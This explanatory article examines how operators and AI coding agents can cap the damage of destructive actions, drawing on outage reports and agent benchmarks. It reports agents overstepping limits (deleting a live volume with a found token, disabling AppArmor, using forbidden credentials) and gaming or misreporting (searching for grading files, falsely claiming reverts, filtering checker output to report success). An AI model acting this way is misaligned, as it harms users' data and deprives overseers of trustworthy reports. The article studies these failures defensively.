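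CloudKitchens' earlier method is closer to what a solo operator might try first. The company ran its service in three regions and waited an hour after updating each one so that engineers could stop a bad release. Many faults still went unnoticed until they reached the third region.

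## How can a lone operator cap the damage of one action?

A staged rollout stops only if a person or script notices a fault, whereas a limit on blast radius blocks any command that exceeds it, even when the operator is sure the command is right. The limit can restrict where a command acts, whether it can delete anything permanently, how much it changes and how fast. Such limits matter especially for agents, which in Abdelwahab's view often have no real sense of blast radius.

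### The Amazon S3 outage of 2017

S3 is Amazon's file storage service, and many websites and other Amazon services depend on it. On 28 February 2017, an engineer investigating a slow billing system ran a command to remove a few servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the engineer was authorized to do this and was following an established procedure, but entered one input incorrectly, so the command removed more servers than intended.

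Some of those servers supported the index that records where every object is stored, which S3 needed for every request. Others supported the system that allocates space for new objects. Both systems lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, which Amazon hadn't done in its larger regions for many years. The command ran at 9:37. S3 began serving files again at 12:26 and was working normally at 13:54.

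Amazon then changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly, which gives engineers time to notice a mistake. The tool also now blocks any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity, even if nobody notices the mistake.

A small service can also have a minimum number of running copies. In Kubernetes, an operator who runs six copies of a program can set `minAvailable: 4`, and the system will then refuse to move copies off their machines if fewer than four would remain. The rule covers only these moves, so the operator can still delete the copies directly or delete the whole program.

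### Limits on where a command can act

The simplest limit is a credential that works in only one environment. Railway offers access tokens for a whole account, a workspace, a project or a single environment within a project. The PocketOS agent had found a token for the whole account. If that token had covered only the test environment, the agent's request to delete the live volume should have failed.

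Restricting the types of command a login can run doesn't replace this. In one of the scripted mistakes that Kaya and colleagues tested, a cleanup meant for test data ran on live data. None of the sets of restrictions they tried blocked it, because the login could delete rows in both places.

A separate account for production limits the damage further, since a token from the test account has no rights there, however broad its permissions are. In AWS, the owner of several accounts can also attach a "service control policy" to the production account to prevent even its administrators from deleting databases.

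Operators need to check what each restriction still allows. Railway can hide an environment's settings and logs from members who aren't administrators, but they can still release new code to it. An agent with non-administrator access couldn't read the production password but could still release faulty code.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) proposes giving agents no permanent login. A separate program, the broker, issues a temporary login for an approved action on a named object, such as opening a port in one firewall. If the cloud provider's permissions can't specify the port number, the broker checks it before passing on the request. The login expires after 60 seconds on Kubernetes and after 900 seconds on AWS, the shortest time AWS supports. Expiry prevents later misuse but does little to stop a fast mistake such as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds according to Computing's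 *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

### Deletion protection and delayed deletion

Deletion protection blocks the deletion of an object until someone switches the protection off. Amazon's managed databases have a setting for this, and Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting rejects any plan that would delete the marked object. Both can stop an operator from accidentally deleting a database along with other things, but neither protects the rows inside it.

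Elasticsearch, a search database, has a weaker protection. By default, it blocks commands that use a wildcard to delete collections of data, such as everything whose name starts with "staging". In 13 of the trials by Kaya and colleagues, it blocked a total of 14 such deletions. The agents then deleted or emptied the same collections, using their names in 12 of the 13 trials. This did no harm because the tasks had asked for a cleanup of test data, but it shows that a rule about how a command selects its targets doesn't limit what the command can delete.

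Delayed deletion keeps data for a while after a delete command. The delay has to be long enough for the operator to notice the mistake and reverse it. ClickHouse allows only eight minutes. Railway's 48 hours would be enough on most working days, but if an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday, the data is gone by 6 p.m. on Sunday.

### Counting effects instead of commands

A limit on the number of commands is easy to set, but it doesn't cap the damage a single command can do. A limit of 50 requests a minute would not have stopped the PocketOS agent, which deleted the whole volume with one request.

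*Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes a similar case at Google. An engineer tried to send one rack of machines for disk erasure. The rack was part of the company's content delivery network, which keeps copies of files close to users. A faulty query selected every machine in the network, and the erasure slowed users' requests and took two days to clean up by hand. The engineer had made a single request for one rack, so only a count of the machines selected would have exposed the error.

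MySQL's safe-updates mode, a common database safeguard, also doesn't count the rows a command will change. An operator turns it on by starting the command-line client with `--safe-updates`. MySQL then rejects any update or deletion that neither selects rows by a key (an indexed column such as the order number) nor includes a row limit. This catches the common mistake of forgetting the condition and changing the whole table. But the operator chooses the row limit, so MySQL still allows a deletion with a limit of one million rows.

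The same mode limits query results to 1,000 rows unless the query sets its own limit. An operator who lists the rows before deleting them could see only 1,000 when 40,000 match. Running a count query instead avoids this.

In PostgreSQL, the owner can cap how many rows one statement deletes by attaching a trigger to the table. The trigger is a small program that runs after each deletion, counts the deleted rows and cancels the statement if there are more than 500. The agent's login must not own the table, or the agent could remove the trigger. The login must also lack permission to use `TRUNCATE`, which empties the table without setting off a deletion trigger.

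The reported number of deleted rows can be too low. Many databases can delete a customer's orders automatically along with the customer, but PostgreSQL reports only the customers as deleted, so the orders table needs its own trigger to limit deletions.

### The greatest possible loss

If a limit counts effects over time, the operator can calculate the worst case:

greatest loss = permitted rate × time to detection

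With a limit of 50 deleted records a minute and a check every ten minutes, a mistake can destroy at most 500 records before the check reveals it.

The time to detection has to include everything up to the moment the deletions stop. If the check takes a minute to run and stopping the job takes another, the bound rises to 600 deletions. Some rate limiters also let unused allowance build up. If 200 saved deletions can run at once, the bound becomes 800.

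The calculation also assumes that the check always finds the fault. If each check has an independent 20% chance of missing it, the loss exceeds 500 records in one case in five, and the average loss for a long-running fault is 500 ÷ 0.8 = 625 records. Without any check, a table of 10,000 records would be empty after 200 minutes, so the rate limit would only slow the damage.

The check must also keep working when the system it watches fails. During the S3 outage, Amazon couldn't update its status page for two hours because the page's control panel depended on S3. An agent that stores its monitoring script on the volume it is cleaning up has the same weakness.

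A minimum record count limits the loss even if the error goes undetected. If the database refuses any deletion that would leave fewer than 9,000 of the 10,000 records, the loss can't exceed 1,000. The operator could use both limits, so that a check normally stops the damage at 500 records and the minimum stops it at 1,000 if the check fails.

### Who sets the limit, and who can lift it?

A limit chosen for a single task can be very tight. If the task is to delete 37 abandoned shopping carts, the operator can set the limit at 37. The platform's own limit is set without knowledge of the task, so it has to leave room for the largest routine job.

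An operator who misunderstands the task will also choose the wrong limit. For example, an agent that mistakes 9,000 real orders for test data will set its limit at 9,000, but a platform limit of 500 would still stop it. It makes sense to use both the operator's limit and the platform's, and let the lower one apply.

A platform limit offers this protection only if the operator can't easily get around it:

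| Limit | How the operator could get past it |
|---|---|
| MySQL's safe-updates mode | Switch it off with one statement |
| Elasticsearch's refusal of wildcard deletions | Name each collection |
| ClickHouse's delayed deletion | Add the word `SYNC` to the command |
| Terraform's `prevent_destroy` | Edit the text file |
| Deletion protection on an Amazon database | Switch it off, if the login has that right |
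| Railway token for one environment | Find a broader token |
| AWS policy on the production account | Log in to the account that manages the policy |

MariaDB's *--sql-safe-updates* describes a version of MySQL's rule that the owner sets when starting the server. This version covers programs that connect without the command-line client, but a session can still switch it off. A rule in an agent's prompt is weaker than anything in the table because nothing enforces it, as Techzine notes about PocketOS.

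Google's automation requests approval from a central service before acting on machines. The service can limit the rate of an action, for example by allowing at most 1% of a datacentre's load balancers to be decommissioned an hour. It can also cap how many machines restart at once, or stop approving actions if recently approved ones caused trouble. Perot and Schulman say the service has prevented many outages since 2009, but give no figures.

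A solo operator can write a small program that holds the real login and accepts only a few types of request. Google did something similar for security reasons when it took away engineers' general administrator access to its machines. Engineers now send requests to a program that makes the change and logs who asked, what they asked for, and the result. Google also requires code review for changes to that program. A solo operator has no reviewer, so an agent should not have write access to the operator's version.

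### Blocked work, rising limits and split damage

Every limit will sometimes block legitimate work. For example, MySQL's safe-updates mode can reject a correct statement that selects rows by a key if the database can't use the index, which can happen when the statement compares a text column with a number. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge restrictions by wrongful refusals and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks prevented.

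Blocking too much can also cause mistakes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an organisation that ran agents internally for a year and found that those with very narrow permissions made decisions from incomplete information. Broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences. This is one organisation's account of its own experience, but it suggests restricting writes more tightly than reads, except reads of passwords and other secrets. Restrictions may reduce performance only modestly. In the database experiments, restricted logins lowered success on ordinary tasks by at most 9 percentage points, though on three of the systems agents did so badly even without restrictions that no drop could show.

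An operator who keeps running into a limit will be tempted to raise it. If they raise the rate from 50 to 500 deletions a minute for one large job and forget to lower it, every later mistake could delete up to 5,000 records instead of 500. Google allows exceptions, for example to install an urgent security fix faster, but each one applies only to particular machines or actions and expires automatically. A lone operator can also make exceptions expire automatically and require a different login to grant them. An unattended agent that reaches the limit should leave the job for its owner.

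Many small commands can also add up to the damage that a cap on single commands is meant to prevent. One safeguard is to keep a running total outside the agent's control. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends budgets for tool calls, time and risk, partly because they fix a point at which the agent must stop, escalate or roll back. A daily budget of 1,000 deletions would still let a persistent fault empty a table of 10,000 records in ten days, while requiring the table to keep at least 9,000 records would stop the deletions on the first day.

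A cap on totals doesn't help when harm comes from a combination of steps. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous", and recommends several layers of limits, from the files a program can reach to its network access and spending. *Cordon* (2026) explains why a check on single actions can't catch such combinations. For example, an agent may read a secret in one step and send a message based on it in another. If the check receives the same information for a harmful sequence and a harmless one, it can't block only the harmful one.

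The operator can limit the damage any one session can do by splitting permissions between sessions. A session that can read customer records gets no access to outside networks, and a session that can send messages can't read the records or any files the first session wrote.

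## Which of these practices do language-model agents carry out?

Splitting permissions between sessions works however the agent behaves, because the owner does it beforehand, but most of the other practices depend on the agent to carry them out. An agent that can write a backup command won't necessarily run one before a risky change, so what agents do unprompted matters as much as what they can do when told.

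There is little evidence of either kind for agents that change systems. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, which draws on 185 works, finds comparatively strong evidence for agents that look things up or diagnose faults, and much less for agents that change configurations or carry out operations themselves. Two benchmarks from 2026 provide some of the missing evidence. UnderSpecBench tests whether agents stay within what a user asked for, and InfraBench tests the state they leave a system in. Neither reports how often agents follow each of the five practices, so much of the evidence is indirect.

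### How agents respond to unclear requests

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built UnderSpecBench from 69 kinds of routine job, such as deleting old branches of a project or restarting a test service. They wrote each request in 32 versions, or 2,208 prompts in all, by varying three things:

- how clearly the request states the intended action (four levels)
- how clearly it identifies the object, from a unique name to something like "the old one" (four levels)
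- whether the action affects a contained test area or a shared, live system (two levels)

The system and the correct action stayed the same across all 32 versions. Agents worked in isolated containers with confirmation prompts switched off. After each run, a script compared the changes with lists of what the agent should have changed and what it should have left alone. The agent committed a boundary violation if it changed the wrong object or did more than the job required, such as deleting the right branch with too broad a command.

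The agents acted about as often when the blast radius was large (64.0% of runs) as when it was small (65.5%). They were no more careful when it was large, since 43.0% of those actions were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 42.4% when it was small. The two cases differed only in the wording of the request, so an agent that inspected the system would have found the same files in both. But a cautious operator would still hesitate more after reading that a system was live.

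A vague target did far more harm. Among runs where the agent acted, the share of safe successes fell from 67.9% when the request named a unique object to 8.6% when the description was vaguest. Agents did ask more questions as the target became less clear. Ji and colleagues suggest this is because a missing target gives an agent something specific to ask about, while a large blast radius indicates danger but no particular missing fact.

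The five combinations of agent program and model behaved quite differently:

| Agent and model | Acted | Crossed a boundary, share of all runs | Crossed a boundary, share of runs with an action | Asked a question | Stopped at a plan, dry run or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% | 10.4% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% | 25.7% |
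| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% | 7.0% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% | 18.6% |

The paper's abstract reports that 55.8–67.8% of runs crossed a boundary, but this range covers only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the share was 27.0–46.3%. Even the lower range is high for routine work, but most of the requests were deliberately vague, so it doesn't predict how often agents go wrong in ordinary use.

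All the models were small or older, and current leading models may do better. But a more capable model won't necessarily cross fewer boundaries. DeepSeek-v4 had the highest share of safe successes, at 36.8% of all runs, but it also crossed boundaries most often because it acted much more than the others.

### Dry runs

Any agent that can run commands can add a preview option when told to. UnderSpecBench gives some idea of how often agents stop at a preview unprompted. The last column of the table includes runs that ended with a dry-run report, but Ji and colleagues combined these with runs in which the agent only analysed the problem, wrote a plan or stopped without a clear question. The share of dry runs alone is therefore unknown, but it is at most 25.7%, the highest combined share for any configuration in the table.

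The harness affects what an agent does when it stops before acting. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs under the Codex harness but only 10.5% under OpenCode, where it more often stopped at a plan or dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit way to do it.

One recommendation is that a harness not let an agent end its run with a vague dry-run report, so that the agent asks a useful question instead. This makes sense when a user is there to answer. An unattended agent would get no reply, and if the harness made it continue, it might guess when it could have stopped harmlessly.

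UnderSpecBench also doesn't report how many agents previewed a command and still ran it on the wrong object, so its results don't show whether reading the preview helped.

### Backups

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent program and model, with three attempts at each of 12 repair and installation tasks. In one task, agents needed to copy data before working on it. The agents had administrator rights and typically 30 minutes. They ran with the vendors' default settings and no instructions beyond the task, so the results mostly show unprompted behaviour.

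In this task, the agent had to recover data from a damaged SQLite database. SQLite can write changes to a separate log and merge them into the main file later, in a step called a checkpoint. Even opening the database to inspect it could trigger a checkpoint that discarded the pages needed for recovery. Copying the files first would have preserved those pages.

In 13 of the 18 configurations, at least one attempt opened the database before preserving the log. This figure doesn't measure how many attempts went wrong, because a configuration counts the same whether it made the mistake once or three times. The other five were presumably the ones that scored perfectly on every attempt, which used Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K3. These were also among the six best configurations overall, so stronger models may be better at avoiding this mistake. But some scores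 may be too high, because several agents searched for the grading files, mostly during this task.

Copying a file is mechanical, but it was hard to recognise that just looking at the database could change it. The agent wouldn't have needed to recognise this if the harness had copied the files before the session began.

The task tests one unusual hazard. Gao and colleagues don't report how often agents made a backup before an ordinary risky change, such as deleting records, or whether the agents ever tried to restore a backup.

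### Rollback

Agents sometimes undo changes without being told to, which can destroy data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, notes that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made while the model was working. If an agent treats unfamiliar edits as errors and resets the whole folder, the rollback also removes someone else's work. The same can happen when a user asks the agent to "reset the branch" and it chooses a command that discards unsaved changes.

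UnderSpecBench includes two jobs in which agents were told to roll something back, one involving a test release and the other a service's configuration. The results are available only for the wider groups of tasks:

| Group of tasks | Runs that went beyond the required scope | Safe successes |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment and traffic, including the release rollback | 59.8% | 16.6% |
| Infrastructure and monitoring, including the configuration rollback | 77.2% | 12.6% |
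| The seven other groups | 14.4–37.6% | 24–35% |

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to shared controls. Deleting a branch affects one object, while changing how traffic flows can affect services not named in the request. This is a particular problem for rollback because operators often need the same controls to reverse a release. However, the requests were often vague, so the figures don't measure how well agents follow precise rollback instructions.

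Agents also have to notice that a rollback is needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs. In 31% of them, an agent, tool or automatic check flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. Agents did better in the YoloFS experiment, where they saw a summary of their file changes after each command. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but immediate feedback on each command probably helps.

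### Staged rollouts and limits

Another deployment job in UnderSpecBench is to increase a canary's share of traffic, which tests whether the agent changes the right setting by the right amount. It doesn't test whether the agent would choose a canary unprompted, pick sensible measures or wait long enough before extending the release. InfraBench's published results don't cover these decisions either, and its usual 30-minute limit leaves little time for waiting.

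Agents sometimes remove limits that get in their way. One InfraBench task was to install a storage system on seven machines. Linux has a protection called AppArmor that restricts what each program can do, and one of its profiles blocked the installation. Two agent configurations switched AppArmor off broadly, while other attempts dealt only with that profile. The broader fix increased the damage that any later mistake could do.

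Gao and colleagues flagged only 27 such actions among 16,511 recorded commands, and most were searches for the grading files. The true number could be higher because the logs were incomplete and a language model reviewed them.

### Do mechanical steps go better?

If mechanical steps are easier for agents, they should do better at copying, restarting and deleting than at interpreting results. Neither benchmark compares the two kinds of step directly, but InfraBench's results by type of check offer some evidence:

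| What the check tested | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Function: does the repaired system work? | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
| Durability: does the repair survive a restart or a reapplied configuration? | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
| Cleanup: has the agent removed leftover files, old settings and incident markers? | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |

Many of the missed steps were simple. An agent might change a setting in a running program without saving it to the configuration file, so the fix is lost when the program restarts. In another task, the agent had to restore access to a research data service and clear a marker showing that the incident was still open. Strong attempts passed 14 of the 15 checks but left the marker in place. Gao and colleagues attribute this pattern to agents stopping when they see a sign of success.

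The cleanup figure should be interpreted cautiously because it comes from only two tasks. Agents cleared the incident marker in 1 of 54 checks in one task and passed 188 of 432 checks in the other, which involved a job scheduler. The scheduler task has eight times the weight because it had eight times as many checks. Weighting the tasks equally would lower the average to about 23%. Agents could see the requested operation but not the checks, so some may not have known how much cleanup the owner expected.

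The expectation therefore seems to hold only after someone has decided that a step is necessary. Removing a marker is mechanical, but it takes judgement to realise that the job isn't finished until the marker is gone. Listing the cleanup steps in a script would settle in advance which ones are necessary.

Even simple steps can fail when the model performs them itself, as when a small model miscopied version numbers in the experiments on stale writes. In UnderSpecBench, even when the request identified a unique target, agents exceeded the required scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted, though some of those requests were vague about the action.

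### Why agents miss errors in their own previews

Suppose an owner asks an agent to delete all test accounts from a shop. The agent assumes that any account without orders is a test account, and its preview lists 3,100 such accounts. The list looks the way the agent expected, so it approves the deletion and removes thousands of real customers who hadn't bought anything yet. The agent missed the mistake because it checked the preview against its own plan instead of the owner's request.

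A slip would be easier to catch. If the agent had accidentally selected accounts with orders, the preview would have contradicted its plan.

This difference limits the value of repeated self-review. Suppose half of an agent's errors are slips and half are misunderstandings, and that a review catches 90% of slips but only 10% of misunderstandings. One review would catch half of all errors. If reviews were independent, a second would halve the remainder and leave 25%. In fact, it would leave:

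0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 41%

That is still optimistic, because it assumes that the second review has an independent chance of catching each misunderstanding. If the model repeats its first judgment on those, about 46% of errors remain, and further reviews could never bring that below 45%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the model relies on the same wrong belief both to act and to check its work.

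A rules file contains standing instructions that a coding agent reads before it starts work. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave one 278-word rules file to four coding agents and graded their programs with tests the agents couldn't see. One rule required an idempotency key for any operation a caller might retry, such as a payment. Another was to choose the strictest reading when a requirement was ambiguous.

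Codex required keys for operations where the task hadn't asked for them, and its average score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The tests it wrote itself passed in all 36 steps because they relied on the same interpretation, so they couldn't reveal that it had understood the task differently from the person who set it. Dhuri accepts that the file's wording made this interpretation defensible, so it may not have been a mistake.

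Agents don't always correct a mistaken belief when later evidence contradicts it. In the failed runs studied in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, errors typically occurred about a fifth of the way through, and the symptoms appeared much later. The paper also describes an agent, working in a simulated company, that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for Alex's reply, although evidence of the mistake appeared twice in the record.

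These cases don't show how often an agent would approve its own faulty dry run. Measuring that would require giving the same previews to the agent that wrote the command and to one that had seen only the owner's request.

### What written instructions change

Dhuri also tested whether the rules file would stop agents from taking forbidden actions. Three of the agents, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, worked with permission prompts off. In one set of tasks, the access token for the job had expired or belonged to the wrong environment. A file the agent didn't need contained a more powerful token, and a document described an administrator's command that would destroy data.

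For this test, the file included a rule against using any credential that the agent hadn't been given for the task. Each agent ran five tasks without a rules file, with this file, and with a neutral file of similar length:

| Behaviour | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for confirmation before the destructive action | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| OpenCode's use of the token reached the service | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

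Agents often asked for confirmation without being told to, and the file didn't make them ask more often. The apparent drop from 11 to 8 could easily be chance. For an agent working alone, asking amounts to stopping, which was safe here.

The rule about credentials may have changed what OpenCode did. OpenCode used the token in every run without a rules file and in four of five runs with a neutral rules file. With the file that contained the rule, it tried once to use an administrator's token for the destructive command, but a filter outside the agent blocked the request. Five runs are too few to show whether the rule made the difference, and the other two agents never used the token under any condition.

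The main comparison failed because of an error in Dhuri's script. Agents with and without the rules file were supposed to run both with and without the filter, but all of them ran with it. The study therefore can't show how often the rules file alone would have prevented a forbidden request.

Agents sent 11 forbidden requests across 90 runs, and the filter blocked all of them. OpenCode sent all 11, in five runs. A forbidden request reached the service in seven of the 45 comparable runs with a neutral file and no filter. The filter worked whether or not the agent followed its instructions, but it could block only requests that Dhuri had listed in advance.

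Instructions can also help by making the task clearer. In UnderSpecBench, naming the exact object was the easiest improvement for users to make. An exact name can also make a limit outside the agent more precise, because a script can check a command against a named object but not against "the old one".

### What developers report about destructive actions

OpenAI has tried to reduce discarded edits through reinforcement learning. While GPT-5.3-Codex practised tasks, a simulated user made conflicting edits, and OpenAI rewarded the model for leaving them alone. The company also added instructions to Codex for the model to ask about conflicting edits.

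OpenAI then measured how well models preserved users' changes and avoided destructive actions. In its summary of the system card, the vendor OwnYourAI gives scores of 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex, 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Zvi cites the same scores in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* and points out that GPT-5.3-Codex still fails to avoid a destructive action in 12% of cases.

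Later models have been evaluated in other ways:

| Measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive behaviour in OpenAI's internal simulation | GPT-5.5: 0.003% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.019% |
| Went beyond the authorised target on a difficult or impossible task | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The rates differ widely because the evaluations serve different purposes. A simulation of everyday work rarely gives an agent an incentive to destroy anything, while a test built around an impossible task does so every time, so neither rate can be converted into the other.

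In *The Agentic Blast Radius*, Vaughan (2026) reports the simulation rates from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and quotes its explanation that Sol was too eager to finish tasks and tended to assume an action was allowed unless the user had clearly prohibited it. This suggests that telling such a model only what to do gives it too little guidance.

Users later reported that GPT-5.6 models had deleted their files. According to 0dev, a news aggregator, OpenAI responded with new instructions for Codex, stronger automatic checks on risky deletion commands, and further reinforcement learning.

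OpenAI reports that potentially destructive actions such as data loss and excessive access were significantly less likely with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, than with Sol. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Those flags cover more than deleted data, so destructive actions may not have fallen by half.

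The comparison of 48% with 0% comes from an evaluation that OpenAI designed after a security incident at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Sol's figure is for the model without its production safeguards. A result of 0% doesn't rule out occasional failures, since even 100 trials without one would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. All these figures come from the developer's own tests. A test based on a known incident also may not show how a model behaves in an unfamiliar situation.

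### Do demonstrations teach the purpose of a practice?

Developers can also train models on demonstrations, which are records of people or other models doing a task well. A record of a careful database change might show the operator making a backup, checking its size and then running the update. A model trained to reproduce such records could learn that a backup has to survive the change and be usable afterwards, or it could learn only that a backup command usually comes before an update.

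Ordinary demonstrations can't easily distinguish these possibilities, because both lead to the same commands when everything goes well. Most records of successful changes also end without anyone needing the backup, so they show the operator making it but rarely show what would have made it useless.

The difference would appear when the usual command no longer serves its purpose. A developer could test for it with cases that don't occur in the training records:

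- The backup command reports success but writes an empty file.
- The only free space is on the disk that the agent is about to erase.
- The dry run lists 9,000 records when the request mentioned about 40.
- The task only reads data, so a backup would add nothing.

A model that had learned what these practices are for should detect the first three problems and skip the backup in the fourth case, while one that had learned only the usual steps would go through them each time.

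None of the experiments described here makes this comparison, so they offer only indirect evidence on the question. In UnderSpecBench, the agents' caution hardly changed with the possible damage, although the purpose of caution is to limit damage. Codex's use of idempotency keys may also have gone beyond what their purpose required, but the file told the agent to read rules strictly. Neither study shows what was in the models' training data.

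It is similarly unclear what models learned from OpenAI's training on conflicting edits, even though it used rewards. A model could earn the reward by learning to protect other people's work in general, or just by learning not to undo edits that appear during a session. The evaluation also focused on preserving users' changes, so a model that had learned either could score well. The higher rate of destructive behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol might mean that the training didn't carry over to other situations, but the models and the tests were too different to tell.

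## How can an agent appear to comply without reducing risk?

An agent that has learned only the usual steps of a practice can complete all of them and still leave the data as exposed as before. It can also skip them and report them as done. Both are faked compliance, and the agent's final report may look the same as one written after careful work.

### Five forms of faked compliance

Faked compliance takes five main forms. All the examples in this table are constructed, and they concern a small online shop.

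| Form | Constructed example | Observation that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a step that was not done | The agent reports a backup but never ran the backup command | The command log contains no backup, and the storage contains no new file |
| Doing an empty version | The backup contains the table definitions but none of the rows | A restore test finds no orders |
| Doing it on the wrong object | The agent previews a deletion on the test database, then runs it on the live one | The two commands contain different database addresses |
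| Doing it and ignoring the result | The canary fails 8% of orders, above the written limit of 1%, and the agent releases the change to everyone | The logged failure rate was over the limit before the release widened |
| Choosing a success test that cannot fail | After a rollback, the agent checks only that the website responds, which it does even with an error page | The same test passes on a copy that someone has deliberately broken |

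These observations help only if they come from records that the agent can't edit.

Real agents have done similar things. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collects 547 safety failures that users of coding tools reported on GitHub. In one of them, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live service without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the user objected, the agent claimed that it had reverted the file and that a comparison with the earlier version showed no changes. The changes were still there, and running the comparison again would have shown them.

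An agent may also act as if it had completed a step it skipped. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a flight-booking agent that was supposed to take a snapshot of a page to see its contents. It skipped the snapshot but reported that it could see the reservation details. It then added two flights to a real calendar as confirmed and told the user that the booking was complete. The log of its tool calls showed that it had never verified the booking.

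Ordinary scripts can produce empty runs too. *Goal-Autopilot* (2026), a paper on preventing unattended agents from making up results, reports an accident in its own experiment. The researchers had added an option to the command that started two comparison systems. The program rejected the option and stopped within a second, but the scripts around it hid the error and returned a success code. The harness marked all 2,100 runs as done, although none of them had used a language model.

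The researchers noticed the bug only because both systems appeared to have fabricated every result. They admit they would have missed a bug that produced a believable rate of 30%. They could also have spotted the bug from the running times, since no agent can finish a long task in under a second. If a backup normally takes ten minutes but finishes in two seconds one night, it is suspect for the same reason.

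A genuine check on the wrong object can be harder to spot. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pushed a fix and reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but it had checked an older version because the new one hadn't started. A canary could fail in the same way if both groups are running the old version, because the comparison will show no difference. The operator can prevent this by having every health check return the version number of the program it checked.

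The DataTalks.Club deletion began with a preview that didn't affect what happened next. A script that compared the number of objects in the plan with the number Grigorev expected could have stopped the agent from applying the plan.

A success test that can't fail is often based on the agent's own assumption. *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) put old code back into 34 open-source projects and asked agents to remove it without breaking anything. In one project, explainshell, the Kimi model deleted a method that the current version still needed, then wrote a test that checked only whether the method was gone. That test passed, but an existing test file started failing because it called the missing method.

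The researchers had hidden that test file from the agents, so Kimi had not ignored a warning. But its own test could only confirm that it had carried out its plan, which was itself mistaken. An operator with access to the existing tests can run them before and after a change and look for any that stop passing. In RepoClean, all seven models broke tests that had been passing, in a total of 115 of 791 runs. In 72 of those runs, the agent also repaired at least one failing test file, so checking only for progress would have missed the new damage.

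Filtering a check's output can also turn a sound check into one that can't fail. In the study by Yang and colleagues, one agent ran a tool that checks code for errors, but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The agent then reported "All clean". A later run found a formatting error and showed that the tool prints the same "Checked" line when it finds errors.

### Three causes of a false report

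An agent may give a false report because it made a mistake, because its training rewarded the appearance of success, or because it intended to deceive. Each explanation needs different evidence to support it.

The case that an agent made a mistake is strongest when the record shows the source of its false belief and its later actions fit that belief. Kimi's test meets this standard fairly well, since an agent that believed the method was obsolete would naturally check that it was gone.

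Weak checking could explain many false claims of success. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, tested ten agents on command-line tasks. They identified the moment when each agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that state in a fresh environment and ran the official tests on it. They could then compare the agent's own checks with the right answer:

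| Measure, averaged over ten agents | Result |
|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent went on to check | 99.53% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check found an error | 61.43% |
| Solutions that really were wrong when the check found an error | 92.65% |
| Solutions that really were right when the check found no error | 51.52% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.36% |

The agents almost always ran the check, but solutions that passed were correct only slightly more than half the time. This is partly because only about 30% of their first solutions were correct, judging from the averages. If 90% had been correct, a pass on the same checks would have been about 95% reliable. A pass on an agent's own test is therefore least reliable on the tasks the agent finds hardest, where its owner most needs a warning.

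Luo and colleagues also found that agents can learn to check their work better. They let a small model attempt a task, then had a stronger model take over, check the result and repair it. Training three small models on records of the stronger model's work raised their success rates by 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points. This suggests that some false passes come from a lack of skill, although the models may also have become better at making repairs.

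Training could teach an agent to sound successful. If an evaluator gives higher scores to confident reports without examining the work, the agent can raise its score by changing only its wording. Showing this would require training the same model with and without such a reward, and finding that the rewarded version claims success more often while the quality of its work is the same.

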